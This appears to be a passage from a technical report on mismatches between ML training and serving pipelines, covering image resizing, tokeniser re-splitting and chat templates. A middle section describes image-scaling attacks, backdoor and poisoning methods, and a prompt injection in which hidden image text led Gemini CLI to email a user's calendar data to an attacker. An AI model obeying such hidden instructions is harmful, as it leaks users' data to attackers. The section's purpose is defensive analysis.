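| Changed number conversion | at most 0.02 | Dakkak and colleagues |
| Colour converted to another format and back | 0.05 to 1.2 | *SysNoise* |
| No cropping | 0.1 to 2.0 | Dakkak and colleagues |
| Different decoder | 0.1 to 2.0 | *SysNoise* |
| Different resizing method | 0.2 to 4.0 on average, 9.3 at worst | *SysNoise* |
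| Red and blue swapped | 11 to 14 | Dakkak and colleagues |
| Red and blue swapped, on phones | 7 to 19 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Wrong scaling, on phones | up to 20 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees, on phones | 21 to 39 | Qiu and colleagues |

(The text of *MLModelScope* puts the loss from skipping the crop as high as 7.5 points, but the paper's own results show no more than 2.0.)

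The last four rows show plain mistakes. The app gives no error message, but anyone who runs a few hundred labelled pictures through the finished app will notice them. Many developers don't run that test. Qiu and colleagues explain that app developers often don't know what the training code did, because the scaling may happen deep inside the training software. Rotating the picture did the most damage, even though most of the models had seen randomly rotated or flipped pictures in training.

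Differences between decoders and resizing methods are harder to notice. A live service has correct labels for few of its images, so a one-point loss in accuracy is hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary changes in what people upload. ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 76.4% accuracy, lost 1.0 point from a change of decoder and up to 1.7 from a change of resizing method, which is as much as it gained from moving to the much larger ResNet-101.

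For most models in *SysNoise*, all three replacement decoders reduced accuracy by almost exactly the same amount. This suggests that DALI differs from Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, which are nearly interchangeable. Earlier tests by Wang and colleagues support this, with those three giving accuracies within a few hundredths of a point of each other. The accuracy loss from changing decoders therefore depends on which two an operator combines, and the figure of up to two points does not apply to every pair.

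The loss also depends on the model and the task. Larger models in the same family usually lose less. The 9.3-point loss came from using the worst resizing method with MCUNet, a tiny model for microcontrollers. In object detection, where a model locates things as well as naming them, changing the decoder had almost no effect, but changing the resizing method lowered the usual detection score by up to 3.2 points. Neither change mattered for models that label every pixel of a street scene.

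*SysNoise* reports losses as large as 9.97 points in classification and 10.67 in detection. These figures combine the effects of pre-processing with those of differences inside the model and in the handling of its output, so they are larger than the losses from decoding and resizing alone.

A loss of accuracy understates how many answers change. If a new decoder turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point, but 9% of the answers have changed. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Pitchai Muthu, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on different phone models, partly because of compression and the processing that cameras apply before saving a file. An operator who uses the model's answers as labels would carry those disagreements into the next retraining set.

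The record-by-record test for fraud features also works for images. Qiu and colleagues built a tool that saves the result of each step on the phone, runs the same file through a trusted copy of the training code and compares the results. If they differ, the tool checks for likely causes, for instance by swapping red and blue to see whether the images then match. Writing such a check takes about four lines of code with the tool and 25 without it. The comparison requires a correct reference, which app developers often lack.

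### Models that split a picture into tokens

The classifiers in these experiments are several years old. Newer *vision-language models*, which answer questions about images, divide an image into pieces and convert them into tokens, which the language model processes along with the text. The image's size and shape can therefore change the amount of input as well as its values.

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) studies boundaries at which one extra pixel of height or width changes the number of tokens or tiles the software uses. Two libraries that round a target height of 447.5 pixels differently could put the same photograph on opposite sides of such a boundary. To separate the effect of the boundary from that of the resize itself, the researchers compare pairs of images on opposite sides of a boundary with pairs that also differ by one pixel but get the same number of tokens or tiles.

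Adding blank borders, a common way to fit a picture into a fixed shape, can also reduce accuracy. In *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), accuracy fell by at most 10% when the researchers added borders in both directions, but by 5–18% when they added them in only one, although this produced fewer tokens. The paper attributes the second drop to the extreme proportions, which give tokens positions that were rare in training. Enlarging the pictures by half helped several models and harmed others.

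*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that JPEG quality settings can change the ranking of models with similar scores, even among settings of 70 and above, which look nearly the same to people. The models were tested on tasks that required them to interpret marks drawn on a picture. The paper recommends using a fixed quality setting or, preferably, a lossless format.

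### A hospital model on a cheaper ultrasound probe

A resizing mistake can easily look like a weakness in the model, as a medical preprint from October 2026 shows. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a small model to outline the fetal head in hospital ultrasound images so that software could measure its circumference. The average error was 2.34 mm on other images from the hospital collection. They then used the same model on images from a handheld probe that costs $1,350.

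The hospital images are one and a half times as wide as they are high, while the probe's are taller than wide. Squeezing a probe image into the model's input shape flattens the head to less than half its proper height relative to its width. The alternative, *letterboxing*, shrinks the image evenly and fills the rest of the input shape with black.

| Images and method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Hospital images | 2.34 mm |
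| Probe images, resized directly | 49.45 mm |
| Probe images, letterboxed | 16.59 mm |
| Probe images, letterboxed to find the head, then cropped around it | 16.12 mm |

With direct resizing, the model underestimated the size of every head. The researchers had reversed the distortion before measuring, so the error came from the outlines the model drew on flattened heads. The results also varied far more between five separately trained copies of the model, as one might expect, since none of them had learned these shapes.

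Gao and colleagues write that pre-processing accounts for about a third of the gap in error between the hospital device and the probe. Their figures suggest about 70%, since the best method removes 33 of the 47 extra millimetres of error. A third is roughly the share of the gap that remains. The remaining error is still nearly seven times the hospital error, so correct resizing did not make the model work equally well on both devices.

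Some of the remaining error may not come from the model either. The researchers compared the probe results with a measurement taken on a different machine the same day. Against a manual tracing of the probe image, the error was only 10.48 mm. For ten patients, they also had the sonographer's own measurement on the probe image, which differed from the hospital record by more than the model's did. The study is small, with 18 analysed images from one clinic, after the researchers excluded ten whose hospital record didn't seem to match the image. But the effect of direct resizing is too large for these problems to explain.

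### Copying the pipeline or training for variety

The obvious remedy is to decode and resize images exactly as in training. Dakkak and colleagues have engineers list the pre-processing steps in order, along with the software versions, in a text file that their platform follows when it runs the model. Wang and colleagues saved the finished grids of pixels instead of JPEG files, so that others could reproduce their tests. An operator could log live inputs in the same way. At one byte per value, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours takes about 150 kilobytes, so a million pictures take about 150 gigabytes. Saving the resized pictures as new JPEGs would take less space but change the pixels again.

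Copying the training pre-processing exactly isn't always possible. A phone or camera may not support Pillow, and its hardware decoder may be much faster than any replacement. If all the devices use the same decoder, the operator can train with it. With many kinds of device, the operator would need a separate model for each, or one model that tolerates the differences.

To get such a model, Wang and colleagues picked a resizing method at random for each training step. They trained ResNet-50 this way and tested it with six methods, three from Pillow and three from OpenCV. (*SysNoise* reports the same experiment again.)

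| Resizing in training | Accuracy with Pillow bilinear | Accuracy with OpenCV bilinear | Worst of six methods | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear only | 76.6% | 75.3% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| OpenCV bilinear only | 75.8% | 76.7% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| Random mix | 76.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 76.2% |

Compared with training on Pillow's bilinear method alone, the mix scored 0.4 points lower when training and use matched, but 3.7 points higher in the worst mismatch. That trade-off is worthwhile for an operator who doesn't know what devices its customers own. But training on OpenCV's bilinear method alone achieved nearly as much. OpenCV's method produces rougher pictures than Pillow's, and a model trained on rough pictures seems to handle smooth ones better than a model trained on smooth pictures handles rough ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from including rough pictures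 rather than from variety itself.

Mixing decoders in training did not appear to lower scores. A model trained with Pillow alone scored 76.4% with Pillow and 75.3% with FFmpeg, while the mixed model scored between 76.4% and 76.5% with each of the three decoders. The lower score with FFmpeg is odd, because the same paper found it nearly identical to Pillow for other models. The tests also used only tools that were used to train the mixed models, so they don't show how such a model would perform on a phone that uses different ones.

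General methods for making models robust did worse. Ordinary *data augmentation*, which trains a model on artificially altered pictures, helped with decoders but not with resizing. The evidence on *adversarial training*, which uses pictures altered to fool the model, is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that strong versions made accuracy vary less between resizing methods but lowered it from about 76% to 53%. In *SysNoise*, adversarial training made accuracy drop more when the decoder or resizing method changed.

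Test-time adaptation, which lets a model adjust itself to live images, made the losses larger. With one such method, TENT, ResNet-50's average loss from a change of decoder rose from 1.0 to 4.8 points, and its loss from a change of resizing method rose from 0.8 to 4.7. The researchers suspect that adaptation did harm because the original differences were too small for it to correct.

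## Images built to change when they are resized

In an *image-scaling attack*, a person builds a picture that shows one thing at full size and another after a program shrinks it. Someone who knows which pixels the resizing method copies can choose the result in advance. In the earlier row of pixels, the thin, bright blade could vanish or stay fully bright, depending on which pixels were copied.

### Controlling 1% of the pixels

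Suppose a system shrinks a photograph from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 with the nearest-pixel method. It copies one pixel from each block of 10 by 10, so it uses only 10,000 of the original million pixels, or 1%. Anyone who sets those 10,000 pixels controls the entire image the model receives. A person looking at the full-size photograph mostly sees the other 99%, perhaps with some faint speckle.

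Larger uploads make the disguise easier. If the original is 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, the program reads only 0.25% of them.

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) explained the idea with a picture of 4 by 4 pixels shrunk to 2 by 2, which leaves three quarters of the pixels free to disguise the smaller picture. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated the making of such images. Given two pictures, their program looks for the smallest change to the first that makes its shrunken version match the second. One of their examples looks like a sheep at full size and a wolf when shrunk.

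An adversarial example exploits a weakness in a model, so a more robust model may resist it. Robustness doesn't help here, because the resized image the model receives is a clear picture of a wolf, and "wolf" is the correct answer.

The attack worked against the default resizing methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building neural networks. Xiao and colleagues then tried it on image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which don't disclose how they resize pictures. The researchers worked out the settings within minutes by sending each service up to 150 test images. They then altered 935 pictures of other things so that each would shrink to a picture of a sheep. Three of the services gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer every time. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of the pictures as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun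 and Tencent confirmed the problem and started fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

These figures cover only the services' answers, so they don't show whether the pictures would have fooled a person. The originals were only 800 by 600 pixels, and Microsoft's service appeared to shrink them to 227 by 227 with a bilinear method. Shrinking them this way uses up to 43% of the original pixels, by the formula below, so the sheep may well have been visible at full size.

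### Which library settings are exposed

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why the attack succeeds. A resizing program moves a small window across the photograph in steps and calculates each new pixel from the old ones inside the window. Let β be the factor by which the picture shrinks, which is also the length of each step, and let σ be the width of the window. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the program reads at most this share of the pixels:

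σ² / β²

When the window (σ) is narrower than the step (β), the program skips the pixels between windows, so an attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. The attacker can increase β by uploading a larger picture, but σ depends on the software.

For the photograph shrunk from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100, the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in three libraries give these shares:

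| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 4% | 1% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 16% | 1% | 100% |
| Area averaging | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pillow's bilinear and bicubic windows widen with β, so they cover every pixel. TensorFlow's figures are low because of how it positions the window. When the factor is a whole number, as here, the window is centred on one pixel and all the neighbours get a weight of zero. An engineer who chose the bicubic method for its quality would get the nearest-pixel method instead. OpenCV has the same problem when the factor is an odd whole number.

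The researchers inspected versions from around 2019, so operators should check the versions they use. In those 2019 versions, the defaults in Caffe and TensorFlow were vulnerable. PyTorch, Torch's successor, was better protected because it used Pillow's bilinear method, but programs that called Pillow directly got the nearest-pixel method by default. These differences may explain why *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes only some platforms as vulnerable by default, while Xiao and colleagues found a problem in nearly all the defaults they examined.

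Quiring and colleagues tested the disguise by showing attack images to 36 people and asking what they could see. The participants missed most of the hidden pictures with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the shrinking factor exceeded five, but always noticed them with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

The attack still controlled what the classifier received from Pillow, succeeding 87% of the time with the bilinear method and about 100% of the time with the bicubic one. Pillow therefore protects a system only if somebody looks at the full-size picture. Without that check, the attacker can upload an ordinary picture of a wolf and doesn't need to disguise it.

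### Defences that held

With area averaging, changing one pixel in a block of 100 can move the average by at most 2.55 brightness levels out of 255. To raise the average of a uniform block from 50 to 200, an attacker would have to change at least 74 of its pixels, which would be easy to see.

Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area averaging. Both produced the intended answer every time, but the hidden picture was always visible at full size, even when the attacker chose pairs of pictures that already looked similar. The attack that changed as few pixels as possible still usually had to change about half of them, and never fewer than 28%.

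Area averaging leaves faint traces of the altered pixels in the small picture. In the tests, these traces sometimes led the classifier to a wrong answer, though not the one the attacker had chosen. That might be enough for a seller who only needs the marketplace's model to miss a knife.

The researchers' other main defence removes these traces with a filter. Before the program shrinks the picture, the filter replaces each pixel the program will read with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours the program will also read. If an attacker has set one pixel to 230 and its neighbours are all close to 60, the filter changes it back to about 60. This stopped every attack and restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of the attack images. It also preserved the answer for about 99% of ordinary pictures, and took much less time than running the classifier.

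Attackers who knew about the filter could beat it only by also altering many of the neighbouring pixels. Changing even 20% of them left clear marks, and participants in a second user study noticed the great majority of these attacks.

Few defences against manipulated inputs have held up this well. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to the fact that resizing, unlike a neural network, is a calculation simple enough to analyse completely. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* is also encouraging, reporting that antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it, lowers performance by only a couple of percent.

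An operator who switches to area averaging should retrain the model with it as well.

### Training images that change after review

Resizing can also hide data poisoning. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested two kinds of poisoning by an insider who can alter the training images but not the training process, and who knows the resizing method and the model's input size.

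The first was a backdoor, in which the attacker adds a black square to the corner of some training pictures and relabels them as the chosen class. When the attacker altered 5% of the training pictures, the backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. The success rate was the same when the square appeared only after resizing.

The hidden square left a patch of noise at full size, which a reviewer could miss in a quick check. The wrong label would be easier to spot, so hiding the square won't get a lorry labelled "cat" past a reviewer who reads the labels.

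The second kind of poison keeps every label correct. For example, to make the model classify one particular photograph of a dog as a cat, the attacker blends the dog into photographs of cats at 30% strength.

The resizing trick hides the faint dog that a reviewer might otherwise notice. The reviewer sees an ordinary cat labelled "cat", and the blend appears only in the resized version used for training. Quiring and Rieck tested 50 combinations of a target picture and a wrong class. The attack succeeded more often as the number of altered pictures grew, and hiding the overlay reduced the success rate only slightly. The overlay was invisible even on close inspection because the changes were small and spread over the whole picture.

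They also tested two automatic detectors proposed by Xiao and colleagues. Both shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. One compares how often each brightness level occurs, and caught 94.5% of the blended pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. The other compares where in the picture each level occurs, and caught 48.2% at the same false-alarm rate. Neither could reliably detect the hidden squares, which change too little of the picture. An attacker could also make blended pictures much harder to detect by adjusting the brightness levels to match.

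Even with a 94.5% detection rate, the better detector would raise mostly false alarms if few pictures were poisoned. If 100 of 50,000 training pictures were poisoned, for example, it would flag about 95 of them and 499 clean ones, so five in six alarms would be false. Someone would then have to examine all the flagged pictures at the size the model receives.

Detection has since improved. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports new methods that reliably catch attacks that change the whole shrunken picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector, and strong results for attacks that change small parts of it. A detector can alert an operator to tampering with the data, whereas safe resizing may defeat the attack without anyone finding out.

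The poisoning experiments used a small, simple classifier and CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256. They show that resizing can conceal a poison without weakening it much, but not how many poisoned pictures a current model would need. A more refined backdoor might need far fewer than 5%. Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had poisoned a public dataset this way, and Rieck said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had yet reported an attack.

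### When a correct review produces a wrong label

An outsider might achieve something similar through a feedback loop. In the marketplace, two kinds of disguised photograph could turn a correct review into a wrong label:

| What the reviewer sees | What the model receives | Model's decision | Reviewer's label | What the next model may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Knife | Listing removed | Harmless | Knives are harmless |
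| Knife | Spoon | Listing allowed | Weapon | Spoons are weapons |

In the first case, the seller appeals, and the reviewer sees a spoon and reasonably restores the listing. The resized image, which shows a knife, then enters the retraining set labelled "harmless". In the second, the seller may only have wanted to sell a knife, but a buyer's complaint leads to a label that damages the next model. The model's own verdict of "harmless" would have been a better label, because the resized image shows a spoon.

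The attack can work even if the marketplace runs identical resizing code on every photograph in training and use, and a record-by-record test finds a perfect match. Consistency also helps the attacker in one respect, because a poisoned picture works only if the training program shrinks it as the attacker expected.

So reviewers have to see the processed picture. A photograph would be difficult to judge from 224 by 224 pixels alone, so it makes sense to show the original beside it and have the reviewer report any disagreement between the two. The smaller version should show the exact pixels that the model received. It should not be a thumbnail made by the reviewer's web browser, because Xiao and colleagues found that the attack can affect browsers too.

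The same applies to automatic filters. If a filter shrinks uploads to 300 by 300 pixels and the main model uses 224 by 224, a picture may look harmless at the first size and show something else at the second. Checking the original file doesn't solve this either.

### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

The early attacks replaced one object with another. An attacker can instead hide written instructions in an image if the target model can read text in pictures. This is a form of *prompt injection*, which means planting text in material that a model processes so that the model follows it as a command.

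*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by security researchers at Trail of Bits, describes successful tests on deployed products. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Instructions that appeared only after the picture was shrunk made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. Newer models are less likely to need a fixed picture size, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads.

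The assistant could do this because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, using Zapier's default configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. The command-line tool also did not preview the shrunken image.

Trail of Bits demonstrated the hidden-instruction attack on Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI product Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one, so even an attentive user would not have seen the version the model received. The researchers did not publish success rates, so we can't tell from these tests how often the attack would work on an ordinary user.

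Google's response is available only second-hand, in a summary by AllMind AI. According to the summary, Google acknowledged the research but said that the product wasn't vulnerable in its default configuration, because the user first had to disable safeguards. This fits Trail of Bits' account, since the researchers used Zapier's defaults. The response is a fair answer about the theft of calendar data, which depended on automatic approval, but it doesn't address the difference between the picture a user sees and the one a model receives.

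Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If shrinking is unavoidable, the product should show users the processed image, even in command-line tools. Above all, the researchers recommend requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Google also lists user confirmation among its defences against prompt injection in Workspace, its office software.

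A hidden instruction could also make the feedback an operator collects misleading. Someone reviewing a logged conversation would see an ordinary holiday photograph followed by a bizarre answer. Unless the log included the shrunken version of the picture, the reviewer would probably blame the model, and the next version might be trained to correct a fault the model didn't have.

### Should an operator vary the resizing?

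These attacks are easier to prepare when the resizing method is fixed and well known, so changing it unpredictably may help. Keeping it secret offers little protection alone, because there are only a few popular libraries and methods to choose from. Xiao and colleagues identified the settings of four commercial services from outside, and Trail of Bits could usually do the same with a set of test pictures.

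Random variation is harder to overcome. Suppose an operator randomly picks one of four resizing methods for each upload, and a hidden picture appears with only one of them. A single attempt succeeds 25% of the time, but an attacker who tries ten times has a 94% chance of at least one success. Someone poisoning a training set can make up for the lower success rate by sending four times as many pictures.

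Variation also causes problems for everyone else. The same photograph might get different scores on two occasions, which makes appeals and tests harder to settle. Engineers would need to log the random choice with each picture to reproduce what the model received. Xiao and colleagues suggest removing random rows or columns of pixels before resizing, but warn that the operator must take care to preserve image quality.

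Quiring and colleagues tested a random version of their filter, which replaces each important pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. Like the median filter, it stopped the standard attacks, and it was faster. However, it changed the classifier's answer for between 2% and 11% of ordinary pictures, compared with about 1% for the median filter.

A fixed method that uses every pixel is the better choice for classifiers. Area averaging and the median filter both resisted attackers who knew exactly how they worked, so the operator doesn't have to keep them secret.

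Trail of Bits is more sceptical about choosing a "safe" method, since attacks aren't limited to the nearest-pixel, bilinear and bicubic methods that its own tool supports. Hidden text may be harder to prevent than a hidden picture of an animal. Quiring and colleagues' attacks had to turn the whole picture into another one, whereas faint letters in a dark corner require much smaller changes. If a model can read letters that a person overlooks, the letters might survive any resizing method or work without resizing, so better resizing couldn't replace a confirmation step.

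An operator who still wants random resizing should train the model on the same mixture of methods.

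## Language model outputs split into different tokens for training

A program called a *tokeniser* pre-processes text for a language model by splitting it into tokens and replacing each token with a number. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers may go through this step again before training reinforces the high-scoring ones. The updated model then writes the next answers, and this feedback loop can run for more than a thousand rounds in one training job.

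Usually one program, an *inference engine* designed for speed, runs the model to produce the answers, and another, the *trainer*, calculates how to adjust the model. If the engine passes on the answers as text, the trainer has to split them into tokens again, and the new tokens may differ from the ones the model chose.

### Two ways to split "having"

Most language models use *byte-pair encoding*. It starts with a vocabulary of single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges two tokens that often occur side by side into a new, longer token. These merges only add tokens, as *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* points out, so the shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary.

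To split new text, the tokeniser applies the merges in the order in which the algorithm created them. Suppose an invented vocabulary has these five:

1. i + n → in
2. in + g → ing
3. a + v → av
4. h + av → hav
5. av + ing → aving

The first three merges turn "having" into h + av + ing. The fourth joins "h" and "av" to give hav + ing, so there is no separate "av" left for the fifth to join with "ing". In "saving", the fourth merge doesn't apply, so the fifth joins "av" and "ing" to give s + aving.

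A model doesn't follow the tokeniser's rules when it writes. It picks one token at a time, and it can pick h and then aving because both are in its vocabulary. The saved text is "having", which the tokeniser splits into hav + ing. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example. If the answer scores well, training rewards hav + ing, a token sequence the model never produced.

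The harm isn't obvious, because both sequences spell the same word. Suppose the model uses the standard split with probability p and the unusual one otherwise. As in the calculation for false chat ratings, rewarding the standard split pushes the model towards it by 1 − p, and rewarding the unusual one pushes the model away from it by p. If both earn the same reward, the average push is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

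as it should be, since the reward gives no reason to prefer either. But a trainer that splits the text again gets the standard split every time, so the average push is 1 − p. With p = 0.9, good answers push the model towards the standard split by 0.1. Bad answers push it away by the same amount, which makes unusual splits more common and the mismatch more frequent. The two effects cancel only if the word is equally common in good and bad answers.

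### Storing the token numbers

vLLM is a widely used inference engine, and Agent Lightning is Microsoft's open-source framework for training *agents*, models that use tools over several steps. In October 2025 the two teams described the problem in vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, using the capitalised word "HAVING". Agent software usually communicates with the engine through an interface that used to return only text. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can also return the token numbers of the prompt and the answer, and the trainer can use those directly. Like logging features at serving time, this saves what the model actually used instead of reconstructing it. *Polar* (2026) and *ProRL Agent* (2026) describe training systems that do the same.

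The vLLM account attributes unstable training to token mismatches but gives no measurements. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, converted answers from four models to text and split them into tokens again. The mismatch rate was highest for a small Qwen model solving school maths problems, where 5.2% of the answers came back with different tokens. The rate for the other three models never exceeded 0.4%. Even in the worst case, the differences affected no more than 0.08% of the tokens. Most of the differences joined tokens that the model had written separately, and about a quarter moved a boundary between tokens, as in the word "having".

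To find out how much such changes matter, Dong and Qin deliberately split some tokens in two. Splitting about one token in 25 changed a single training update roughly half as much as using a different batch of answers did. The shifts in the update pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up during training.

The effect on the finished model is less clear. Dong and Qin ran 18 pairs of training runs, one using the original tokens and the other with a tenth of them split. The original tokens gave higher accuracy in 14 pairs. Their average advantage over all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. The planned analysis, which excluded two pairs, found a clearer advantage of 2.9 points, but Dong and Qin acknowledge that the exclusion rule favours the original tokens. A tenth is also 125 times the highest rate they found in ordinary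 re-splitting, so the harm is probably small for single answers.

Storing the tokens is still the better remedy, because giving some tokens more weight in training can't generally undo the mismatch. For example, a model might choose among the strings aa, ab, ba and bb, and be rewarded for ab. If each string is one token, increasing the probability of ab lowers the total probability of the other three and usually changes the ratio of ba to bb. If each letter is a token, the update doesn't change the probabilities of the letters that follow an initial b, so that ratio stays the same. Dong and Qin prove that when ba and bb have different probabilities, only weights of zero make the two updates agree. The proof covers a simple model with a separate table for each way of splitting the strings, not a neural network.

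### When the text changes as well

The trainer has more chances to get the wrong tokens when a model works as an agent. When the model calls a tool, the engine converts the call from text into a structured object, and other software later writes it out again for the next step, which can change the text. In an example from Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), the model writes "false" and the software puts "False" in the conversation history. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes extra spaces after commas and colons. Some software also repairs invalid calls, so training never penalises the mistake. Cursor's Composer once went unpenalised for invalid calls in a similar way, because the engineers discarded them.

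Such changes also make training more expensive. If each step of a conversation exactly extends the tokens of the previous one, the trainer can process the whole conversation once. If the tokens change at every step, it needs a separate example for each step, including everything before it. For n steps of equal length, that means processing 1 + 2 + … + n step-lengths instead of n, which is

(n + 1)/2

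times as much. Five steps cost three times as much, as Prime Intellect calculates. A 40-step conversation, a normal length for a coding task according to LMSYS, would cost about 20 times as much.

In the coding experiments by He and colleagues, only 36% of conversations stayed whole, and the average conversation produced 2.4 training examples. Conversations split because of token mismatches, but also because agents summarised long histories or started helper agents.

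Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) offers a single rule as the remedy: never re-tokenise text that came from the model's tokens. The software keeps a growing list of token numbers and tokenises only new material, such as a tool's result. It still converts the model's tokens to text to determine which tool to call, but never converts that text back into tokens.

The engine has to generate from the same list of tokens that is used in training. He and colleagues warn that if the engine received "hav" + "ing" in the conversation history, training the next answer as though it had received "h" + "aving" would create a new mismatch. If an agent replaces its history with a summary, Hugging Face recommends training only on what the model wrote afterwards, so training may use only a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands.

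### Chat templates

A *chat template* turns a list of messages into one piece of text for the model, with markers that show where each speaker's message begins and ends. Different programs may use different templates for the same model. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning warns that identical requests can reach a model as substantially different tokens.

Templates can also delete text. LMSYS reports that the standard templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove the model's reasoning from before the last user message. That saves space in an ordinary chat, but some agent software sends the output of a command as a user message, so the reasoning disappears in the middle of a task. LMSYS fixes this by training with a modified template that keeps the reasoning. An operator who does this should also use the modified template in the released product. Otherwise the live model will have to continue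 from histories with missing reasoning, which it never did in training. Training the model inside the same agent software that will run it after release, as He and colleagues do, avoids this kind of gap.

Few studies directly measure how much a mismatch reduces performance. *CrisisSense-LLM* (2024) reports that a model trained to classify social media posts about disasters lost more than 50% of its performance, in the worst case, when the template used after training differed from the training template. The template set the wording and layout of the task, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect of a wrong speaker marker.

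Using a model's official chat template doesn't always help. In *CaLLM* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 averaged 0.21 on one benchmark with its own chat template and 0.31 with the plain-text Alpaca template. The two tied on another benchmark. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the official template lowered the accuracy of all six models it tested on 200 maths questions. These comparisons changed the prompt but didn't train a model on each format, so they don't measure how much a mismatch between training and use harms performance. They do suggest that operators should test templates on the actual task instead of assuming the official one is best.

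### The same tokens with different probabilities

Even when the inference engine and the trainer have identical tokens and model weights, differences in computation can lead them to calculate different probabilities. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM with FSDP, a common training system, and found a few tokens that one system gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

Much of the difference comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Engines and trainers add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and the order can depend on how many requests the engine handles at once.

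For each token, the *mismatch ratio* is

k = (probability according to the trainer) / (probability according to the engine)

with the same weights and the same preceding tokens in both. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from the *update ratio*, which measures how much training has since changed the token's probability.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has

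1.001^1,000 ≈ 2.7

so the trainer considers the answer 2.7 times as likely as the engine does. At 10,000 tokens the factor is almost 22,000. If the small errors instead went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel, and the product after 1,000 tokens would typically be within a few percent of 1. However, real errors are uneven. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference was small but that occasional tokens differed by a factor of about 2.7 on their own.

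The effect on training resembles that of re-splitting. Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens, and the trainer gives the first a probability of p while the engine gives it q. If both choices earn the same reward, the average push towards the first token is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

which is zero only if the two programs agree. A positive reward moves the trainer's probability towards the engine's, and a negative one moves it further away. (A trainer that always re-splits text in the standard way acts as if q were 1, which gives the earlier result of 1 − p.)

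### Training runs that collapsed

The *Diagnosing* paper introduces VeXact, an engine that gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer, to test whether rounding differences alone could ruin training. It compares VeXact with vLLM on maths problems, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The vLLM run improved at first, then got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on separate test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534.

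A smaller Qwen model, trained with a common method that takes several steps on each batch, kept a reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the result depended on whether the trainer or vLLM supplied the original probabilities for the update ratio. When the trainer recalculated them, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When vLLM supplied them, the reward fell to roughly 0.4 but stayed above zero. The researchers suggest that in the second case, training improved the model as the trainer calculated it, but not always as vLLM ran it. In a short check, 17.3% of token probabilities in vLLM moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none in VeXact.

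This is good evidence that rounding differences can cause a collapse, since VeXact was meant to remove only those differences and the result held for several random seeds. Other runs with vLLM may not collapse, because the tests used mainly maths problems and many operators already use some form of correction.

### Correction weights, matched precision and identical calculations

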